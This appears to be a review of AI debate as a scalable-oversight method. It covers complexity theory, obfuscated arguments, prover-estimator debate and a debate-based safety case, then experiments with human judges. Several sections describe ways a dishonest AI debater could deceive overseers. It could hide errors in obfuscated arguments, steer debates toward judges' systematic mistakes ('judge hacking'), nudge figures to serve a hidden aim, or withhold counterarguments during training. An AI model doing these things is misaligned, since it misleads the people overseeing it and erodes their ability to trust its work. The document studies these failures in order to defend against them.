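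People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which human answers are random. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She has to exclude studies with clear flaws, and for each study she states the probability that a person would find one. Suppose she says 3/4 and Bob objects. The judge then asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

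Small errors in thousands of such probabilities could add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore includes a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is: if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of a given conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. The costs become

(O(K²T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²))

and the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can increase. The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, and a version that they checked by computer uses different ones, so 20 million is not an estimate of what debate would cost in practice.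 But the theorem does not establish that the cost would be low.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the original input and debate transcript, combined, a judge must read. They call the smallest number that always suffices the debate query complexity (DQC). Their theorems, like the original PSPACE result, allow the debaters unlimited computing power.

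Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the address of a gate where she made a mistake. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more: the output Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs. This proves that

DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript that is more than a million bits long.

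The judge cannot manage with much less reading. A judge who reads k bits, each a 0 or a 1, can follow at most 2ᵏ different paths, so there are fewer than 2ᵏ places the judge might look. If each of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at any of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Choosing at random what to read barely helps, because a judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

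The main theorem is that the problems with a DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the input. Any problem that an efficient debate can settle therefore has a debate in which the judge reads only logarithmically many bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20, and the actual number can be higher. Their method uses 43 queries if the circuit has n² gates. That is still very few, but the number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort, because a person who looks up one clause of a contract may have to read several others to understand it.

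### When Bob cannot find the error

In all these protocols, Bob has to know where Alice went wrong. If he doesn't, he can only guess, and in the dispute about 1,024 numbers with a single false entry, he would have to guess correctly ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate.

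*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a protocol that works for some problems even if Bob cannot tell which part of the argument is false. In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone accepts the assumption if most of the published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, because 16 false claims would still leave a majority of 50. If Bob then picks one of the 66 at random, it will be false at least a quarter of the time.

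If Alice says that exactly 50 studies support her, one false claim overturns the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive. If he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims and she splits it into further subclaims. They repeat this to depth d, where a person judges the last subclaim directly.

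The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Alice claims 66 studies, ρ is about 4, but if she claims 50, ρ is 50. If a conclusion requires every one of q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, so he needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but not which of them are true.

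If Alice's original answer is wrong and ρ is at most the agreed limit at every level, she loses with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ

whatever she does. With a limit of 4 and a depth of 5, this is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs would then catch her with a probability of 99 per cent. That is a lot of human judgements, but splitting every claim into 99 parts at each of five levels would produce about 9.5 billion claims to check. If Alice is right and can find an argument that stays within the limit, she can win every time by being honest.

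Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker who is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this bound holds for each argument, not just the hardest ones. The protocol's guarantee also holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same problems, guarantees honesty only on average.

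The protocol can reject true claims. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that one should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. This seems reasonable for a literature review, but a mathematical proof also fails if one step is wrong, as does an argument that a program has no security holes. Alice loses when defending a true claim of this kind unless she has another argument that would still hold if one step were wrong.

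### Learning to win the debate

A theorem may guarantee that Alice has a winning strategy without showing that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap is the main weakness of the theory. Earlier work is mostly about how a judge can check an answer, and it assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. But debate is supposed to be a training method, so the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues also expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning things about the world that people have not, rather than by solving problems that are hard in the sense of complexity theory. They conclude that the theory should be about learning.

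In one model of debate, questions arrive one at a time. A debater called the Proposer predicts a yes-or-no answer and defends it against a Responder, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to a certain set of possible judges. They see the verdicts but never learn the true answers. The theory is about how many of the Proposer's predictions are wrong.

The Responder should therefore try to minimise only the losses it could have avoided, rather than its total losses in the worst case. In the worst case, the Proposer is always right and has arguments that nobody can refute, so the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. Judged by worst-case losses, a Responder that never argues back is as good as any other. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which debaters that minimise worst-case losses get at least a quarter of all predictions wrong on average,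 however long training lasts. If the Responder instead tries to minimise only avoidable losses, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 1.5 in total.

Even with this better goal, opposing each other is not always the best way to learn. In another example, opposed debaters can get half of the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. For cooperating debaters who don't choose at random, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension, d, and prove that it equals the smallest number of mistakes they can guarantee. (This d has nothing to do with the depth of an argument.)

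These examples show that cooperation can be better, but they are tiny constructed problems, not models of language systems. The theory also assumes that cooperating debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, which developers cannot reward when the true answers are hidden. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could agree on consistent lies. Cooperation is safe if the debaters already aim to be right, but the training is supposed to produce that aim.

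Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who makes mistakes. For every d, there are sets of possible judges for which k wrong verdicts cause wrong predictions in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong labels cause only about k wrong predictions in the long run. With debate, a small rate of wrong verdicts may therefore lead to a much higher rate of wrong predictions.

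### What the proofs say about people

The positive theorems all rely on human judgement at the last step. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a reliable algorithm. The later protocols define a correct answer as the one that follows from human judgements, so a successful debate shows what people would have concluded if they had checked everything. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, the debate will reproduce their error.

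Errors are less likely to accumulate in debate than in amplification, because a debate may require only one human judgement. But the debaters help choose which one. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers correctly but always misreads entry 700 as 153 instead of 53, an average error rate of about 0.1 per cent. If Alice knows about the mistake, she can put her whole lie in that entry. Bob correctly traces the lie to entry 700 in ten rounds, but the judge misreads the entry and Alice wins every time.

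A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well debate will work, because a debater may be able to find questions that the judge gets wrong and steer the dispute towards them. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results could still hold if the judge answered some subset of questions wrongly. Irving and colleagues suggest selecting or training better judges, finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence, and using several judges, though using several would not remove a bias they share.

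The lower bounds carry over to people more easily, because a judge who is sometimes wrong will not usually need fewer judgements than one who is always right. A sensitive argument that takes many judgements to check in theory is therefore likely to take many in practice. A protocol could avoid the bound of Li and colleagues by exploiting some regularity in how people judge, but researchers would first have to find such a regularity.

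No theorem can establish whether people can judge the small questions a debate leaves them with. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to whether one line follows from three others, all about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A person with some mathematical training might see that the inference is valid without knowing what the words mean, but might also miss a flaw in a line that merely looks logical. In theory, a judge can decide a debate of 100 statements by looking at only a few neighbouring ones at a time, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

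## Where the theoretical guarantees fail

The guarantees for debate hold only if an honest debater finds the flaw in a false argument and a judge rules on it correctly. By 2020, trials with human debaters had cast doubt on the first condition.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The judges had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning, and had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy hasn't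 seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what was said later. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

The researchers found no such rule against obfuscated arguments. To build an obfuscated argument, Alice picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer. She then defends both statements in the same way, and so on.

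A version in formal logic shows how one error can hide among a thousand plausible steps. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let A be a claim that neither debater can settle. Alice says:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A is true, then F is true", because F is false. If A is false, the false one is "A is true", because an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. Alice then introduces B, another claim that nobody can settle, and replaces "A is true" with two new statements, "if B is true, then A is true" and "if that statement holds, then A is true". If A is true, both new statements are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false.

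She can split every statement like this. Each round doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one error, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, and 1,023 of them are true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows there is an error, but he can only guess where. A step the judge examines at random will be true 99.9 per cent of the time.

An honest argument looks almost identical to a flawed one of the same length. Although every step the judge examines is true, a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be an error somewhere. The judge would have to distinguish steps that are always right from steps that are right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

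Prime numbers are a more familiar example. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice can still argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. If Bob could reliably tell which half of such a claim was false, he could find the factors, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this being too hard. Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so his failure to locate the error is only weak evidence that Alice is right. Barnes and Christiano found no comparably clear sign that the dishonest physics arguments were wrong.

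"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concluded that debate can establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. The proof that debate can answer any question in PSPACE avoids this limit by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Amplification faces the same difficulty, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the assistant can't answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions may look just like a good one. However, the debate trials behind this conclusion covered only one set of physics problems and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors hidden in the arguments.

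### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which Bob does not need to find the error. He only has to say how likely he thinks each claim is. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
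3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together they imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim, and Alice's final score depends on how far Bob's figure was from that judgement.

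Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's opening probability.

In the argument with 1,024 steps, Bob gives F a probability of 0. Alice offers her two statements, and Bob gives each a probability of 1/2, adding that exactly one of them is true. This still implies that F is false, so Alice gains nothing. Bob divides his doubt the same way in every round, and after ten rounds he gives the last step a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024, gaining 1/1,024 each time, and will lose 1,023/1,024 the other time. Her expected gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore zero.

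Alice may instead tell the truth while Bob denies it. Bob must then either change his figures at some point or disagree with the person at the end. The rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more when he does either than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

But Bob may be able to change his figures very gradually. Suppose that a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all necessary and all true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. This is consistent with his denial of the claim, and each figure is only one percentage point too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε. Li and colleagues use ρ as their measure of sensitivity. It was about 4 in the literature review where 66 of 99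 studies supported the claim, and it is 100 for a claim with 100 necessary subclaims.

If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, however much computing power Bob has. If Alice uses any other strategy, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who limits her average earnings to

p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. A prover who is right 80 per cent of the time therefore earns about 80 per cent of the full reward. Once they have trained Bob well, developers could estimate Alice's accuracy from her average score without knowing the right answers. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in this theorem, which an earlier definition of stability had caused.

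### What remains out of reach

Like the protocol of Li and colleagues, prover-estimator debate can reject correct arguments that depend on every step being right. If Alice makes an honest argument with the same structure as the 1,024-step one, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so her reward is 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. Developers would need thousands of debates to distinguish that reward from zero. If the protocol allows only a smaller ρ, Alice may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument, as software such as Lean can, and using prover-estimator debate for the parts that depend on uncertain evidence.

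Alice also has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. A review of 99 studies would therefore need many small splits, and each extra round reduces the reward for honesty.

More seriously, the theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. The proof builds him step by step, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, but each correction requires knowing the truth. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good Bob. And because the guarantee holds only on average, a judge cannot use it to decide whether to trust the result of any particular debate.

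Some knowledge may not fit into a step-by-step argument. Experts can be justifiably confident in an answer because they have seen many similar problems. Barnes and Christiano expect that experts can often reach 90 per cent confidence this way without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. An AI system could have even more knowledge of this kind.

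### Judges who keep making the same mistake

Prover-estimator debate ends with a human judgement, and its theorem assumes that judgement is correct. If the judge picks the wrong side at random in one debate out of ten, an honest debater still wins the other nine, so training favours honesty. But if the judge makes a mistake consistently, a dishonest debater can steer debates towards it, and more training would only make the debater better at doing so.

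Carro and colleagues credit the term "judge hacking" to a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes it as the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Replacing the judge with a jury would not remove mistakes that the jurors share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of AI judges and found that when all the jurors were copies of the same Qwen3 model, their errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 on one test of judging ability. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging nine votes reduces random variation about as much as averaging 1.05 independent votes. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

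Another approach lets one debater, Bob, correct the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 2025 proposal by Irving, which assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob commits to a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob's answer replaces the judge's. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if some argument for her answer would survive any errors Bob is allowed to introduce.

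In the review of 99 studies, if Bob may overrule the judge on 10 per cent of them, he can reverse nine verdicts. If 66 studies support the claim, at least 57 remain and Alice keeps her majority. If only 50 support it, Bob can defeat her by reversing one. The rule also works badly for the list of 1,024 numbers with one entry that the judge always misreads. Bob could correct that entry if he were honest, but he could also falsify another if he were not, so Alice could no longer defend the true total. Protecting against systematic error therefore excludes many of the same arguments as requiring stability does.

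The proposal must also specify which questions ε is a fraction of. If it means all the questions that people normally face, every question about one drug might fit within 1 per cent of them, and Bob could then overrule every judgement in a debate about that drug. The debaters could also seek out strange questions that rarely arise elsewhere and that people usually get wrong. Counting only the questions that trained debaters reach would stop Bob from overruling everything, but a low ε would be much harder to justify because the debaters would have chosen those questions partly because the judge was likely to get them wrong. Researchers could estimate ε by giving larger teams of experts more time to answer the same questions, although this would miss mistakes that the experts share.

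### True statements with a hidden purpose

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict and every statement is accurate, a debater still has some freedom in what to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how a debater could use this freedom to pursue an aim unrelated to the question.

In the earlier debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice states the probability that a person would find a flaw in each study. If she also wants to make one research group look careless, she can slightly raise the probability for each of that group's studies. The protocol has to accept small errors because it estimates the true probability from a limited number of human opinions. Bob has no good grounds to object as long as Alice's changes stay within that margin of error and do not affect the conclusion about caffeine.

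In the version of doubly-efficient debate that Holland and colleagues analyse, the margin is only 1/600 when K, the sensitivity of the conclusion, is 1. The information each nudge reveals about the hidden matter grows with the square of the nudge's size, so halving the nudge quarters the information. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which is very large in a long task.

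They propose that Bob also compare Alice's figures with human judgement over a sliding window of several rounds. Honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out, but nudges in one direction add up and become easier to detect. This gives the judge more work and limits only this strategy, since Alice could still choose which true points to raise. The analysis also measures how much information the transcript contains about the hidden matter, not how much it would change a person's mind.

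Framing can also mislead the judge about the question under debate. Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters make a series of true claims with a false overall implication. The honest debater had to challenge one of the claims and could not object to the implication. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could use that question to explain why the implication was false. The added question doesn't help with a hidden aim, because the judge's opinion of the research group has no bearing on which answer about caffeine is right.

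### Checks that people carry out wrongly

Theorems about debate usually define the correct answer through human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead considers claims that are true or false regardless of what people think, checked by a person who may make mistakes. A single AI system defends a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them one at a time. The person accepts the claim if enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

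For example, the claim might be that multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) gives a third. Redoing the multiplication takes a long time. Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the results, takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person checking never made a mistake, a wrong product would pass five such checks at most 1 time in 32.

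Now suppose that the person makes a mistake in up to 10 per cent of checks. A wrong product passes each check with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.1, and all five with a probability of at most 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. A correct product passes all five with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. More checks improve one figure and worsen the other:

| Mistakes per check | Number of checks | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
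| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 7.8% | 59% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 1% | 5 | 3.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |

With a mistake rate of 10 per cent, no number of checks meets both targets. Making each check easier would help more than adding checks. The paper proves that a series of small checks can sometimes meet both targets when one large check with the same total effort cannot. In its matrix example, five random checks succeed where direct multiplication fails. However, that example uses assumed figures for how demanding each task is, and the paper's simulations involved no people.

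The method also depends on each check having a reasonable chance of exposing an error. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and would need about 3,000 such checks to find it with a probability of 95 per cent. If the organiser also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, almost no correct schedule would pass that many checks. The problem of obfuscated arguments therefore returns, even though only one AI system is involved and the person can choose what to check.

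The error bounds must hold whatever the AI system has said so far, so it is not enough for the person's mistake rate to be low on average. Choosing the checks at random limits how far the system can steer the person but does not remove the person's blind spots.

### A safety case based on debate

Developers who rely on debate will have to deal with all these failures in the same system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for AISI, describes what they would have to show. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, and the main danger is that the system sabotages the work, for example by producing false results. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection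 and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

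The proof for prover-estimator debate gives little support to the claim about training, because it does not show how to find a good Bob (the estimator). A debater might also withhold a strong counterargument during training to keep people from learning of it, and training cannot reinforce a move the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

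Most of the failures threaten the claim that good debaters are usually right. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and asks a human to judge every branch. Obfuscated arguments could make the debate reach a different answer from this process. The process itself could reach a false answer if people make systematic errors or carry out checks wrongly. Alice might also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, has no safeguard against this. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also plan to have a model imitate the human judges during training, and the model may make systematic errors of its own.

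To keep the error rate low after deployment, the company would continue holding debates about the system's work and retraining it on the results. This should help the system adapt to new kinds of tasks. But the retraining uses the same judgements as before, so it cannot correct mistakes that the judges don't recognise.

For the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would take many errors. If the system takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1 per cent are bad, there are about ten bad actions, which is tolerable if a convincing false paper requires 50. Selective framing is a particular threat because a true but misleading statement may not count as an error, and several such statements could distort the company's research over time. The company would also debate each finished paper several times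 and use it only if it passed every time. Repeating the debate would catch more random errors, but a mistake that all the judges share could pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues also give a formula that shows why the case covers only settings that can tolerate some errors. Let L be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions before the company retrains the system, and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. Over T decisions, the company could aim to show that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is at most a constant multiple of

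Lk√T + Lε′T

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls over time. The second term is the loss from errors that remain after training, and its average never falls. The company can accept both losses if L is small. But when one action could cause a catastrophe, L is huge, and the company may never get the chance to retrain.

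In such a setting, the claims that error rates will stay low and that the harm will be tolerable both fail. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach by holding debates about many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Even for settings that tolerate errors, they do not think current techniques are good enough to make the argument strong.

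## Experiments with people judging debates

The theory of debate relies on a person judging one small step correctly. Experiments with human judges have mostly tested the looser claim that people who read a whole debate choose the right answer more often than people who get another kind of help, or none. The results range from no benefit in 2022 to a gain of 28 percentage points in 2024. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the judges could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

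### Early null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates in which each side makes one argument and neither replies. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer.

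The researchers recruited 194 people online as judges and gave them 90 seconds per question. The judges could open the story but did not have time to read all of it. They worked under three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and both sides' quotations, and with the story, the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments.

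This may be because the writers worked independently, so neither could point out flaws in the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

The time limit may also have mattered, although in pilot tests of the single-argument version, judges did no better with 120 seconds than with 60. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because half the arguments were for wrong answers. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Parrish and colleagues do not regard the single-argument result as strong evidence against debate in general. Their judges could also search the story themselves,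 so a debate had less to add.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, in which they heard from only one consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

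The 10-point difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The same few people also supplied all the verdicts. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the two conditions differed in who took part and how much practice they had. The researchers tried to account for these differences with partial controls.

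The judges' scores show a larger problem with consultancy than the accuracy figures do. Each judge reported a probability for each answer and received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50/50 scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The average judge in a consultancy would thus have scored better by admitting ignorance at the start, partly because consultancies dragged on and partly because confident mistakes cost a lot.

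Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of the model's debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also poor at lying in consultancies, where judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Consultancy looks like a good method of oversight if the consultant cannot lie well.

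In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the model debaters more skilful. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the same model, given a second prompt, picked the most persuasive. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and judges knew to trust only those that matched. The researchers trained 30 judges, kept 21, and collected 953 verdicts in the final test.

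These judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60 per cent. Debate's 28-point gain over no help is the largest in this group of studies, and it brought the judges close to people who had read the stories, who scored 89 per cent on a somewhat wider set of questions. Judges who could question the debaters were as accurate as those who read a finished transcript.

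In experiments with model judges, Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The nearest evidence from human judges is the comparison between GPT-4 and the more skilful student debaters. Judges were more accurate with the students than with GPT-4 in debate (84 per cent against 78) and less accurate in consultancy (74 per cent against 80), but neither difference is significant by itself.

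### Evidence or argument?

The debaters could see a story that the judge could not, so each debate gave the judge both extracts from the story and arguments about what they meant. The early experiment by Parrish and colleagues suggests that well-chosen extracts help even without arguments. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included human judges who saw only the quotations from both sides. Some of the gain over judging without help may therefore come from the extracts, and the experiments cannot show how much.

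In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, even though debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent. Who chose the evidence mattered more than how much of it judges saw. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, but if a debater does so, the opponent can quote it.

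The mistakes fit this explanation. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had not used the available evidence well. Each percentage is based on only about two dozen errors, but Khan and colleagues found that the same two problems were the most common among their own judges' mistakes.

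An opponent who reveals concealed evidence is also useful in oversight, if such evidence exists and the judge can trust it. Khan and colleagues admit that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also point out that a model may have learned things in training that it cannot cite. If two systems disagree about which of two research plans will work, there may be no passage either could quote to settle the dispute.

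### People who already have an opinion

Someone judging a debate about an unfamiliar story starts with no opinion, but people often have firm views about public controversies. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite.

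Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. The final gap of 10 points is significant, but the 7-point gain over the judges' first answers is a better measure of what debate added. Consultancy did worse largely because judges gave up correct answers. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49 per cent of the time.

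Debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's views. Mainstream judges ended at 71.1 per cent accuracy after debate and 55.9 after consultancy. Sceptical judges ended at 69.0 and 64.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Sceptics gained about 7 points from debate, as mainstream judges did, but also gained 5 from consultancy.

This was a weaker test of entrenched belief than it might seem, because people's general views about the pandemic had little effect on their accuracy. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0 per cent of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2 per cent. The results for people who were at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer are a more direct test. Debate corrected a third of them and consultancy 42 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at changing firmly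 held false ones.

Debate also made judges' confidence a little more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who said "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that after debate, and was misleading after consultancy.

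### Unfamiliar topics without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden story. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and each person judged only one session. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After the session, most participants answered the specific question again.

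The paper gives a total of 507 participants, though the groups in its results add up to 493:

| What the judges did | People | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
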